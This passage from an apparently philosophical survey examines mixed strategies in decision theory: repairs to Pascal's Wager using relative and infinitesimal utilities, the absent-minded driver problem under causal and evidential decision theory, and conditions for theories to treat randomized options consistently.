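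Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, does not give salvation a number of its own. He measures how good one outcome A is relative to another, B, from a base point Z that is no better than either. With ordinary utilities, this is the ratio

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)]

To extend the idea to infinite value, Bartha defines the ratio by preferences between gambles. A is infinitely valuable relative to B if any gamble that gives a positive chance of A, and otherwise Z, is at least as good as B. He then measures every outcome in the Wager relative to the best one. Salvation gets 1 and all the earthly outcomes get 0, so wagering outright is worth p, and a mixture that selects it with probability q is worth qp. With p = 1/100, the methods compare as follows:

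| | Using ∞ | Using ω | Relative to salvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | ∞ | ω/100 + a finite amount | 1/100 |
| Fair coin | ∞ | ω/200 + a finite amount | 1/200 |
| One-in-a-million lottery | ∞ | ω/100,000,000 + a finite amount | 1/100,000,000 |
| Wager against God outright | finite | finite | 0 |

The last column is the chance of salvation. Bartha accepts that his method builds Schlesinger's rule into a wider theory. The method works only if the agent compares outcomes with the best one, because wagering outright and tossing the coin are both worth ∞ again relative to an earthly outcome. Pascal's third premise therefore becomes a requirement to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome.

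Bartha also gives up the continuity axiom, according to which some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as a dollar. For Pascal, any positive chance of salvation is better than the dollar. Bartha accepts that his version of the argument starts from this preference. The argument shows that someone with Pascal's preferences can be consistent, but it gives other people no reason to adopt them.

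The two theories rule out the tie for a similar reason. Chen and Rubio assume a form of independence on which a strict preference between two options remains strict when each is mixed in the same way with a third. For example, someone may prefer wagering for God to wagering against. Mixing each option half and half with wagering for God yields wagering for God in the first case and the coin toss in the second, so she must prefer wagering outright to the toss. Bartha has an axiom with the same effect. Pascal's ∞ violates both axioms because it makes the two mixtures equal in value.

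### Whether the repaired argument is still Pascal's

Hájek argues that such repairs conflict with Pascal's theology. Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and that salvation is the best thing possible. But if salvation is worth ω, then an outcome worth ω + 1 would be better, and one worth ω² would be infinitely better. Pascal seems to need a value that stays the same when we add to it but shrinks when we halve it, and Hájek doubts that there is one.

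Bartha replies that this problem arises only if we give salvation a fixed place on a scale. Relative utilities measure how it compares with other outcomes, and it is consistent to suppose that nothing is better. One could still imagine a reward infinitely better than salvation, but his theory doesn't require one to exist. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of it is better than a 0.1 chance. Their choice seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to wager, though it matters for interpreting Pascal.

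The wager may not need an infinite reward. Hájek points out that only finitely many people will ever live, so, leaving infinitesimals aside, there is a smallest positive probability that any of them assigns to God's existence. A large enough finite reward would make wagering the best option even for that person. If the smallest probability were one in a trillion and wagering meant giving up 100 units of earthly utility, a reward of a little over 100 trillion units would be enough. Since all the utilities are finite, any mixture of wagering and not wagering is then worse than wagering outright. This version adds the premise that salvation is worth at least this much.

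These repairs also make exact probabilities matter again when there is more than one possible god. If each reward has utility ∞, wagering for any god who offers one is as good as wagering for any other. With relative utilities, Bartha recommends wagering for the most probable god if the rewards are equally good. If that god rewards atheists, atheism is the best wager. Chen and Rubio also find that the right choice depends on the agent's probabilities. They conclude that the Wager is mathematically coherent but is not a compelling argument that people should be religious regardless of how confident they are in theism and its alternatives.

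### Tossing again after losing

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends the original argument without changing the utilities. Suppose you roll a die and will believe in God only if it lands on 1. If it lands on another number, remaining an unbeliever has only finite expected utility, and you face Pascal's choice again. If it was rational to roll the first time, you should roll again. If you keep rolling, you will eventually get a 1 with probability 1. Monton concludes that you may as well believe now.

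Hájek anticipated part of this in an endnote, where he says that your expected utility is still infinite after a losing toss, whatever you do next. Monton compares the toss to a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500, which is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost. Monton is right about the toss itself, but Hájek can still appeal to the chance that you will end up wagering in some other way.

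Robertson replied to Monton in 2012 that the die can get larger with each roll. Suppose your dice have 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on sides. Each roll has a positive chance of landing on 1, so each has infinite expected utility. But the chance of never rolling a 1 is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × … = 1/2

You could therefore follow Pascal's premises at every step and still have an even chance of never wagering.

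Easwaran and Monton answered in the same year with a case where the agent chooses at uncountably many times, as many as there are points in an interval. We can sort these times by the chance of rolling a 1, with one group for chances above 1/2, another for chances between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. There are countably many groups, so at least one contains infinitely many times. The chances in that group are all above a fixed positive number, so if the rolls are independent, the agent rolls a 1 at some point with probability 1.

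The mathematics is sound, but nobody makes uncountably many choices. Someone who plays the one-in-a-million lottery every day for 50 years has only about a 1.8 per cent chance of winning, and each day's play has infinite expected utility. Monton admits that people could not roll dice fast enough in practice, but thinks they should accept the result they would eventually get. Pascal's premises do not support this last step, because they give no reason to wager now rather than roll again.

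At most, Monton shows that someone who can always reconsider cannot settle on wagering against God outright. The ability to reconsider is an assumption added to Pascal's premises, since a device like Hofstadter's button, which acts irrevocably on a roll, would prevent the second choice. Monton also describes a strategy that his argument does not cover, which is deciding to remain an atheist for 50 years and then believe. This strategy has infinite expected utility as long as the person might live that long, and there is no losing roll in the meantime to change that.

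### People who cannot believe at will

Monton limits his defence to people who can choose whether to believe. Most people can only try to believe, and someone who does not try may come to believe anyway. Not trying then also has infinite expected utility, and his argument gives such a person no reason to try.

A more recent version of the objection applies even while someone is making up her mind. Hájek and Jackson describe a 2024 argument by Hájek about a person who gives some probability to deciding in favour of God. Her deliberation already has infinite expected utility, so she has no reason to stop deliberating and wager. Some philosophers reply that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. If so, the expected utility of deliberating is undefined, but Pascal's argument still fails because an infinite value is not greater than an undefined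 one.

Schlesinger's rule does better here, since it favours whatever gives the highest chance of ending up a believer. Hájek and Jackson ask whether that would be trying to wager, intending to wager or something else. Pascal advised taking up religious practices and letting belief follow. Whether this works better than the alternatives depends on how people come to believe, which his three premises do not cover.

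## The absent-minded driver: choosing without knowing which choice it is

Most of the agents discussed so far knew which choice they were making. An agent with a poor memory may not know, and then it matters whether it tosses a coin once for the whole plan or separately at each choice.

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0) and the second leads home (4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (1). When he comes to an exit, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He knows all this while he is still in the bar.

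### Planning in the bar

Because the driver cannot tell the exits apart, his plan must be the same for both. If he always leaves the highway he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. Neither plan takes him home, since that requires driving past the first exit and leaving at the second.

Tossing one coin in the bar does not help. If it selects "always drive on" with probability q, the plan is worth q, which is at most 1. But suppose he tosses a fresh coin at each exit and drives on with probability p. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

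U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best coin has p = 2/3 and gives him 4/3.

| What the driver can use | Best plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | Always drive on | 1 |
| One coin, tossed in the bar | Always drive on | 1 |
| A fresh coin at each exit | Drive on with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |

Adding behavioural strategies therefore changes the verdict, but adding mixed strategies does not. With independent tosses the driver can do something that is impossible with a single toss, whereas the forgetful walker in the background section could do something with a single toss that was impossible with any pair of independent tosses.

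A behavioural strategy can beat every pure plan only if the agent might face the same choice twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition absentmindedness and attribute the general result to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If each choice comes up at most once, the value of the plan is linear in the probabilities used at that choice, so the agent can replace the coin with whichever action is best. The driver uses the same p twice, so his formula contains the product p(1 − p). The two-door game has the same product, because you and your copy also have to act differently while following the same rule.

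An online post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, represents the problem as a short computer program that calls the driver's strategy once for each exit. When randomizing is allowed, each call receives its own random input. Without these inputs, only the pure plans remain. If both calls received the same random input, their outputs would always match, which is equivalent to using the single coin from the bar.

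The driver's problem can also arise without memory loss. Isbell thought of an organization whose many agents follow the same instructions without being in contact. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommendation program that runs separately on many phones. Its designers want to learn which content works best. They would learn very little from a pure strategy, which would show every user the same thing, so they have each phone randomize.

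### Where the driver thinks he is

At an exit, the driver can ask how likely it is to be the first one. The two main answers take their names from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each time she remembers no other waking. "Halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. "Thirders" think it should be 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

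Suppose the driver's plan is to drive on with probability c. On an average trip he comes to the first exit once and to the second exit c times. A thirder counts these visits, so

P(first exit) = 1 / (1 + c)

A halfer starts from the probabilities of whole trips and divides each trip's probability equally among the exits it contains. A trip with one exit has probability 1 − c and a trip with two has probability c, so

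P(first exit) = (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

If the driver continues at each exit with probability 2/3, a thirder thinks the probability of being at the first exit is 3/5, and a halfer thinks it is 2/3. If the driver always continues, both think it is 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein mostly use the thirder's rule, but they find both rules reasonable and have no firm view about which is right.

The thirder's expectations change on the road even though nothing surprising happens. For the thirder, the 2/3 plan is worth 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at an exit, because trips that end at home or at the motel reach two exits and so count twice. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities like this without any new information. A halfer at an exit still values the plan at 4/3.

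### The exchange of 1997

Piccione and Rubinstein presented the case as a paradox. Suppose the driver has no coin and has planned to drive on. At an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now appears to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1, so he wants to abandon the best plan he could make. But if he always leaves at exits, he would never reach the second one, so this must be the first and he should drive on.

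Giving him coins does not remove the conflict, at least on their analysis. A driver who planned p = 2/3 is 3/5 confident that he is at the first exit. He now considers a new probability p for the rest of the trip. From the first exit, the new rule is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4 − 3p. Altogether it is worth

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = (8 + 6p − 9p²) / 5

This reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way has p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call it time-consistent, but it is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, when he evaluates it in the bar.

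The journal, *Games and Economic Behavior*, printed several replies in the same volume. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that planning in the bar and acting at an exit involve different considerations but do not conflict. They object that the calculation lets the driver's present choice control what he does at the other exit. We should separate the probability b with which he drives on now from the probability c with which he drives on at the other exit. For a thirder, choosing b is then worth

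(4b + 4c − 6bc) / (1 + c)

If c is below 2/3, his expected payoff rises with b, so he should drive on. If c is above 2/3, it falls with b, so he should leave. If c is exactly 2/3, every b gives an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

Itzhak Gilboa's reply, *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, rejects the problem's setup. Gilboa argues that we can and should describe decisions so that nobody faces two indistinguishable choices in one run. One way is to replace the driver with two agents and let chance decide which of them gets the first exit. By ordinary conditional probability, an agent who finds himself at an exit should then be 1/(1 + c) confident that it is the first, and the formula of Aumann and his colleagues follows.

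But two agents can follow different rules, which the driver cannot. If one always drives on and the other always leaves, they get home half the time, for an average payoff of 2. We can rule this out by requiring both agents to follow the same rule, but then we must ask again whether one can depart from the rule while the other keeps to it.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered a similar solution. In their "modified multiself" approach, the driver at each exit assumes that his "twin-self" at the other will keep to the plan whatever he does now. They proved that, under this assumption and with thirder probabilities, the driver never gains by departing from the best advance plan. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the approach to games with several players and showed that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. But Piccione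 and Rubinstein were not sure that the approach settled the matter. In their closing reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they explained that their original aim had been to point out problems in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall.

### Four kinds of driver

Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, connects the problem to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which nobody in this exchange mentioned. He argues that the solution depends on whether the driver is a halfer or a thirder and on whether the driver follows CDT or EDT. Under CDT, the driver's present choice has no effect on what he does at the other exit, so c stays fixed while he compares values of b. Under EDT, choosing b is evidence that he does the same at the other exit, so c equals b.

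Setting c = b in the thirder's formula gives

(8b − 6b²) / (1 + b)

which is highest at b ≈ 0.53. An evidential thirder therefore leaves the highway more often than he planned to, because he maximizes his average payoff per exit, when he should care about the average per trip. Schwarz notes that this formula appears in a 2003 paper by Rabinowicz and corrects an oversight in Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. They set c = b, as EDT requires, but kept the probability of being at the first exit at 3/5. If the driver changes his rule to p = 1/3, he should become 3/4 confident that he is at the first exit. The new rule is then worth 1.5, not 1.8, so it is worse than the original plan.

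For an evidential halfer, the value at an exit is 4b − 3b², the same as in the bar. In an earlier draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) concluded from such considerations that halfers face no paradox. That is right if they follow EDT, but a causal halfer who has planned to drive on with probability 2/3 values driving on at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he wants to abandon the plan.

| | Pure actions only | Probability of driving on, with fresh coins | Value of that probability in the bar |
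|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential halfer | Drive on | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Evidential thirder | Drive on | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Causal thirder | No stable action | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Causal halfer | No stable action | 0.74 | 1.32 |

If only pure actions are available, both causal drivers are in the same position as the man in Damascus. If they expect to drive on, leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If they expect to leave, driving on is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0. A fresh coin gives the causal thirder a ratifiable option, but once he has adopted it, it is no better than either action, as in Death in Damascus. The evidential halfer arrives at the same probability and strictly prefers it to every other probability.

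The figure for the causal halfer assumes that he expects the coin at his present exit to follow its known chances. Halfers cannot quite do this, as Schwarz points out for a version of Sleeping Beauty with the same structure. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit. A halfer gives only a 3/8 probability to the toss at his present exit sending him on. A thirder gives this a probability of 1/2, but he gives 2/3 to the toss at the first exit sending him on, so he too departs from the known chances. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz also describes a reading of the case on which the driver's problem remains unstable even when he can randomize.

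### Indecision without a coin

In Death in Damascus, balanced indecision and the ratifiable coin involved the same probabilities. For the driver, they lead to quite different results.

Suppose he has no coin and is sure that he acts the same way at both exits, but does not yet know which way. Let c now be his confidence, at an exit, that he will drive on. Schwarz shows that he should then be c/2 confident that he is at the second exit. Driving on is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c to a causal driver, because it takes him home only if he is at the first exit and would leave at the next. Leaving is worth 4 × c/2 = 2c. The two are equal when c = 4/5. A thirder who is 2/3 confident before the trip that he will end up at the bar will be 4/5 confident at an exit that he will drive on, since trips on which he drives on contain twice as many exits.

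The number 2/3 therefore appears again, but the driver will do the same thing at both exits, however undecided he feels, so he will never get home. Judged from the bar, a 2/3 probability of always driving on has an expected payoff of only 2/3, compared with 4/3 for tossing a coin with that bias at each exit. A causal theorist who treats balanced indecision as equivalent to a coin toss has to assume that the driver would break the tie independently each time.

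### When choices on the road match the plan

The agreement on 2/3 between causal thirders and evidential halfers is an instance of a general result. Building on Piccione and Rubinstein, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that the best advance plan is always stable for an evidential halfer, and that any plan stable for an evidential halfer is also stable for a causal thirder. Tewolde and colleagues give new proofs that show why the two agree.

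If the driver raises p slightly at both exits, the value of his plan changes at the rate 4 − 6p. To a causal thirder whose plan has probability p, driving on once is better than leaving once by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

This is the same rate divided by the expected number of exits. The effect of a small change to the whole plan is nearly the sum of the effects of making that change at each exit separately, and the thirder's probabilities weight the exits by how often he reaches them. At the best plan the rate is zero, so he expects to gain nothing by changing it.

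The agreement holds only for small changes, so a causal thirder can be satisfied with a bad plan. In a slightly simplified version of an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player chooses left, centre or right at up to two points that she cannot tell apart. She gets 5 if she goes left and then right, and nothing otherwise. If she plans to go centre every time, a single departure never gets her the 5, so the plan is stable for a causal thirder. An evidential halfer who considers only pure actions has no reason to change the plan either, because left, centre and right are each worth nothing. But tossing a fair coin between left and right each time has an expected value of 5/4, so the halfer abandons the plan once behavioural strategies count as options.

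To test whether a plan is stable for a causal thirder, we need only check the pure actions, because the value of departing from the plan is linear in the probabilities of the new actions. For an evidential halfer, we have to check every mixed strategy too. He may still miss the best plan if the problem contains several kinds of choice that he can tell apart, because he assumes that only choices of the present kind will change. The driver has only one kind of choice, so an evidential halfer in his position always finds the best plan.

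The other two combinations can lose money on bets. Piccione and Rubinstein's example for halfers has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A causal halfer values it at 5 cents and accepts, but after tails she accepts twice, so she loses 45 cents on average. An evidential halfer takes the second acceptance into account and declines. An evidential thirder makes the opposite mistake. As *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains, she counts tails twice, once in the probability and again in the payoff. She would accept a bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $1 at each waking on tails, because she values it at ⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 2 = 33 cents, but it loses 50 cents on average.

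These bets are evidence about which beliefs work well with which decision theory, but they don't show whether halfers or thirders are right, since each view has a decision theory that avoids the losses. The 2017 paper allows that a different class of games might favour halfers. Schwarz thinks which view is right depends on whether rationality requires a person's beliefs at one time to fit her beliefs at another. If it does, he finds halfing more plausible, and if not, thirding follows.

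The result also applies to Neal's case of an agent who may be a predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers a Newcomb predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. We can suppose that she simulates the agent half the time and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. CDT then favours one-boxing by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $333,000, and one-boxing is also the best plan to adopt in advance.

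This method requires the predictor's response to change continuously with the agent's probabilities, so it does not cover the threshold rule in Newcomb's problem. It also requires the agent's actions on different occasions to be independent once its probabilities are fixed, as they are when the driver tosses a fresh coin at each exit.

### One action or a rule for both exits

There is still disagreement about what the driver chooses when he is at an exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) illustrates the two main answers with a version of the case where only getting home is worth anything. Suppose the driver has planned to leave at every exit, and at the first exit he considers driving on. According to CDT, if he drove on, he would leave at the next exit as planned and get home. According to EDT, he would drive on at the next exit too and miss his turning.

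Piccione and Rubinstein originally calculated a third answer by assuming that the driver can change his rule for this exit and any later one but not for an earlier one. We usually think of the past and the future this way, but the assumption is hard to apply to a driver who cannot tell the exits apart. If he expects to repeat his present reasoning at the next exit, he should also suspect that he reasoned the same way at the previous one, and then his probability of being at the first exit cannot stay at 3/5.

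Aumann and his colleagues avoid this difficulty by holding fixed the driver's behaviour at the other exit, whichever exit that is. But a driver who considers a change then has to imagine himself acting differently in two situations that seem identical to him. This is easy to imagine if he acts on a coin toss, because two tosses can land differently. It is harder to imagine him choosing a different bias for the coin at each exit, since he has the same reasons for his choice at both. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions about the other exit intuitive, but neither universally valid.

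They also suggest that the mistake may be to apply expected utility at the exit at all. In the standard model, the states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, but "I am at the second exit" can be true only if the driver drove on at the first.

Alternatively, the driver may have nothing left to decide at the exits. Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish points where an agent makes a decision from points where he carries one out, and they think he should obviously commit to the best advance plan if he can. If he sets a device to 2/3 in the bar and obeys it on the road, his beliefs at the exits make no difference. Rabinowicz similarly argues, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, that the driver's evaluation of his plan changes but the danger that he will go back on it is only apparent.

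If the driver can toss a fresh coin at each intersection, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer can disagree about what he is choosing and still recommend the same probability of driving on. If he has no coins, their disagreement affects what he does, because under EDT he should drive on and reach the motel, while under CDT he has no stable choice.

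## What invariance requires and what it costs

Tossing a single coin in the bar does not improve the absent-minded driver's best plan, but a coin changes EDT's verdict in the two-door game and makes wagering for God optional. So far we have checked case by case whether a theory gives the same verdict with and without mixed strategies. We can also ask what conditions a theory must meet for adding mixed strategies never to change its verdicts.

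### Three conditions

Two verdicts can match without being identical. A traveller who is indifferent between two trips should also be indifferent to the coins that choose between them, so more options are permissible on her longer list. For a problem with finitely many pure actions, a theory's verdict on the mixed extension matches its original verdict if three conditions hold:

1. Preservation: every pure action that was permissible is still permissible.
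2. Inclusion: every mixture of permissible pure actions is permissible too.
3. Exclusion: nothing else is permissible.

Many theories give each option a value V that does not depend on the other options, and permit the options with the highest value. A theory of this kind satisfies preservation for every finite set of actions if and only if no mixture is worth more than its best component:

V(m) ≤ max V(aᵢ), taken over the actions aᵢ that m might select

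Suppose this inequality always holds, and let a* be a best action in some set. Any mixture of actions in the set is worth at most as much as its best component, which is worth at most V(a*), so a* is still best when mixtures are added. Now suppose the inequality fails for some mixture m. Take the set that contains only the actions m might select. In its mixed extension, m is worth more than every pure action, so the best pure action is no longer permissible.

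If preservation holds, inclusion is equivalent to the condition that a mixture of equally good actions always has the same value as those actions. If a set contains only equally good actions, all of them are best, so inclusion implies that their mixture is also best and has the same value. Conversely, if such mixtures always have the same value as their components, any mixture of a problem's best actions ties with them, and preservation ensures that nothing is better.

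Exclusion requires a mixture to be worth less than its best component whenever its components differ in value. If it were worth as much, it would be permissible in the extension of the set of its components, even though it might select an inferior action. This condition and preservation are together enough for exclusion. Suppose a mixture might select an action that is not among the problem's best. If its components differ in value, the mixture is worth less than the best of them. If they are all equally inferior, preservation ensures that the mixture is no better than they are. The mixture is impermissible in both cases.

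All three conditions hold if values are finite and the value of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the values of the options in it. A mixture of equally valuable options then has the same value as each of them, and a mixture of options with unequal values has a lower value than the best of them.

The conditions do not require linearity, however. Suppose an agent doubles the probability of an outcome worth 0, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then averages. A fair coin flip between 0 and 9 is worth 3 to her instead of 4.5. Her values satisfy all three conditions because they are averages with positive weights, even though the weights are not the coin's probabilities.

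### Which theories meet the conditions

The proofs do not cover Harper's rule or minimax regret, because under both rules the evaluation of an option depends partly on its alternatives. We can still test directly whether each rule meets the conditions. Each "no" in the table gives a case where the condition fails.

| Theory | Preservation | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with fixed credences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
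| CDT with ratifiability (Harper's rule) | No: three shells | No: matching a copy | No: Death in Damascus |
| EDT | No: two-door game | No: matching a copy | No: two-door game |
| Maximin | No: a, b and c | No: a and b alone | No: a, b and c |
| Minimax regret | No: a, b and c | No: a and b alone | No: a, b and c |
| Expected utility with infinite values | Yes | Yes | No: Pascal's Wager |

The failures of inclusion are new. In the penny game where you and your copy each win 1 by picking the same side, heads and tails are each worth 1 under EDT, while tossing a fair coin independently of your copy is worth only ½. Under Harper's rule, if you think your copy is equally likely to pick either side, you may pick either side. But you may not use a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, because if you suppose that you and your copy will both use such a coin, picking heads outright is worth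 0.6 and using the coin is worth only 0.52.

The worst-case rules fail inclusion because some mixtures are better than others. If a and b are the only pure actions, maximin permits both, since each has a worst payoff of 0. In the extension, it permits only the fair coin, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, while a 60–40 coin guarantees only 0.4.

Each "no" means that the condition fails in at least one problem. In many others the theory's verdicts match.

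### Requiring linearity

One way to guarantee invariance is to accept only theories that are linear in mixing. This rules out both worst-case rules. It also rules out EDT, unless we exclude cases like the two-door game.

An argument from exploitation supports part of this requirement. Green, in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, considers someone who holds a lottery. A trader resolves some of the uncertainty and offers a new lottery in place of the rest. Green examines what preferences must be like for a series of such trades never to leave the person with clearly worse prospects than at the start. He relates the answer to independence and to quasiconvexity, the economists' name for the requirement that no mixture be better than its best component.

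An agent who violates quasiconvexity can be exploited in this way. The cautious agent who wants to toss again whenever the coin selects a or b would give up 0.1 in utility for each new toss, and she could keep doing so without improving her position.

This argument does not work against EDT in the two-door game, where the agent has no reason to toss again. It is more relevant to the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, where an EDT agent may want to revise her plan after her device selects cooperation. A failure of preservation is therefore exploitable only if the agent also wants to reconsider.

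The need for invariance also doesn't justify full linearity. The agent who doubles the probability of 0 satisfies all three conditions but violates independence. She is indifferent between the fair coin and a certain 3. But an equal mixture of the coin and a certain 9 is worth 5.4 to her, while an equal mixture of the certain 3 and a certain 9 is worth 6. Someone who thinks these preferences are irrational needs a separate argument for independence.

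If the theory is also meant to describe people, it matters whether they value mixtures as linearity requires. In experiments, people often choose mixtures. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, distinguishes three explanations: people may prefer to mix, make random errors, or be unsure what they prefer. In his two-part experiment, fewer than 15 per cent of observations were consistent with convex preferences, the kind that can make a mixture more attractive than its components. Frequent mixing is therefore weak evidence that people strictly prefer mixtures.

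### Listing every mixture

Another approach is to use the theory to rank options only after adding every mixture. There is then just one list of options, because mixing the mixtures adds nothing new. For example, suppose you toss a fair coin to decide between going left and tossing a second fair coin between left and right. You go left with probability 3/4, which you could also achieve with a single biased coin.

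Always listing mixtures gives an agent without a chance device options that she does not have. It also conflicts with Meacham's argument that a coin changes the decision problem. In economics, it can remove the effect that a model is about. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies an employer who takes advantage of a worker's aversion to ambiguity, and the employer's advantage disappears if the worker can use mixed strategies. The paper mentions the dispute over Raiffa's coin and a consistency condition, proposed by Sophie Bade, that would rule out the mixing required to remove the advantage. Assuming that mixtures are always available would settle this dispute by stipulation.

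It is also unclear what "every mixture" includes. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) distinguishes randomizing before an uncertain state is settled from randomizing afterwards. In its model, late randomization can protect an agent against ambiguity, while early randomization leaves her with an ambiguous option and gives her more events to think about. So a late mixture can be better than both of its components, which violates preservation, and an early mixture of two equally good options can be worse than either, which violates inclusion.

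The absent-minded driver needs yet another kind of option added, because his best plan calls for a fresh coin toss at each exit and is not a mixture of his pure plans. If the agent has copies, we have to specify whether their coins are independent. Even a complete list of options may have no best one, as in Newcomb's problem when the predictor fills the opaque box only if the probability of one-boxing is strictly above one half.

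### Theories of what options are

We could avoid comparing lists of options if we had a theory of which list is correct for each agent. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), there is little philosophical work on this topic because theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) sets three requirements on options. An agent must be able to carry out each of her options, she must believe that she can, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. His main example is a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and getting across would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If "ford the creek" is an option, its expected utility leaves out the danger of trying and failing, because the probability of failing given that she fords the creek is zero.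 Hedden therefore thinks that fording is not one of her options. She can decide to ford it, and the expected utility of that decision includes the danger.

On his view, an agent's options are always decisions. They form a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she decides now to do such-and-such", each of which she can make true. This favours the longer list in the two-door game. Deciding to toss a coin and follow the result is a different decision from deciding to go left, so it belongs on the list of anyone who can make it.

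What an agent can decide may depend on how far she trusts herself. Hedden uses the example of Michael Bratman's account, on which you can decide to do something as long as you do not believe that the decision would be ineffective. On this account, a player in the Platonia dilemma who expects to ignore an unlucky toss cannot decide to follow a single toss. But someone who wrongly believes that she has a coin in her pocket can still decide to toss it. She has the same options as someone with a real coin, which satisfies Hedden's third requirement.

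Hedden also holds that rationality applies to what an agent can do at a particular moment, not to sequences of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar, common view that expected utility ranks only options under the agent's direct control, which she can adopt immediately at will. Hofstadter's button gives an agent this kind of control over a mixture, because it rolls a die and acts on the result. With a coin, she has to toss it and later act on the result herself. On this view, we should evaluate the decision to toss by what she expects to do after seeing the result, which may differ from what the mixture prescribes.

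### Schwarz's conditions and the problem of detail

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) proposes three conditions on options. Ability requires that each option be a proposition that some decision available to the agent would make true. Cover requires that everything the agent can make true result from choosing some option. Maximality requires that no option entail another.

Maximality excludes vague descriptions that would otherwise look attractive. In Schwarz's example, you receive a reward for closing your eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. If you have decided to keep them open but do close them, it will probably be by accident, so "closing your eyes" has a high expected utility. But you cannot get the reward by choosing to close them, because you would then be closing them intentionally. Maximality likewise removes the broad reading of "left" in the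 two-door game, which covers going left for whatever reason, because going left outright entails it.

Schwarz doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions are detailed enough to satisfy Cover. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who finely adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls thousands of slightly different actions but could not say which one he is choosing. The description "He decides to hit the target" does not distinguish them, and an exact description of the forces in his joints would include facts he does not know.

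Jeffrey's solution was to represent an option by the probabilities it gives to various actions. A robot that sends its motors a command to move left might move left with probability 0.8 and stay where it is with probability 0.2. These probabilities come from the robot's uncertainty about the floor rather than from a chance device it has chosen to use, even though the option looks like a mixture. Schwarz objects that Jeffrey does not explain how the robot should work out these probabilities or revise them when it learns that the floor is slippery.

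Schwarz instead gives each internal control state, such as a motor command, its own label in the agent's probability model. The label does not describe an action, and the agent learns from experience what tends to happen when it chooses that label. If the agent has a built-in randomizer with adjustable probabilities, each setting it can select is a separate option. An agent without a randomizer has no such options, though its commands might still have uncertain results.

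### Objections to a single list

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that Hedden's requirements conflict. He uses Frankfurt cases, in which a hidden device would stop someone from making a certain decision. For any decision of yours, there could be someone with exactly your beliefs and desires whom such a device would prevent from making it. The decision is then not an option for that person, so it is not an option for you either, because Hedden's third requirement says that options depend only on the agent's mental states. The same reasoning applies to all your decisions and leaves you with no options. Koon keeps the requirement of ability and gives up the third requirement. Schwarz sets aside cases where something interferes with the agent's control over her decisions, and admits that this excludes possible counterexamples to Ability.

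Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, keeps the agent's perspective. In typical cases, he takes her options to be the decisions she is certain she can make. When she is unsure what she can decide, he allows counterfactuals to be options instead. His list of options could exclude a mixture that the agent could in fact decide on, because she slightly doubted that she could.

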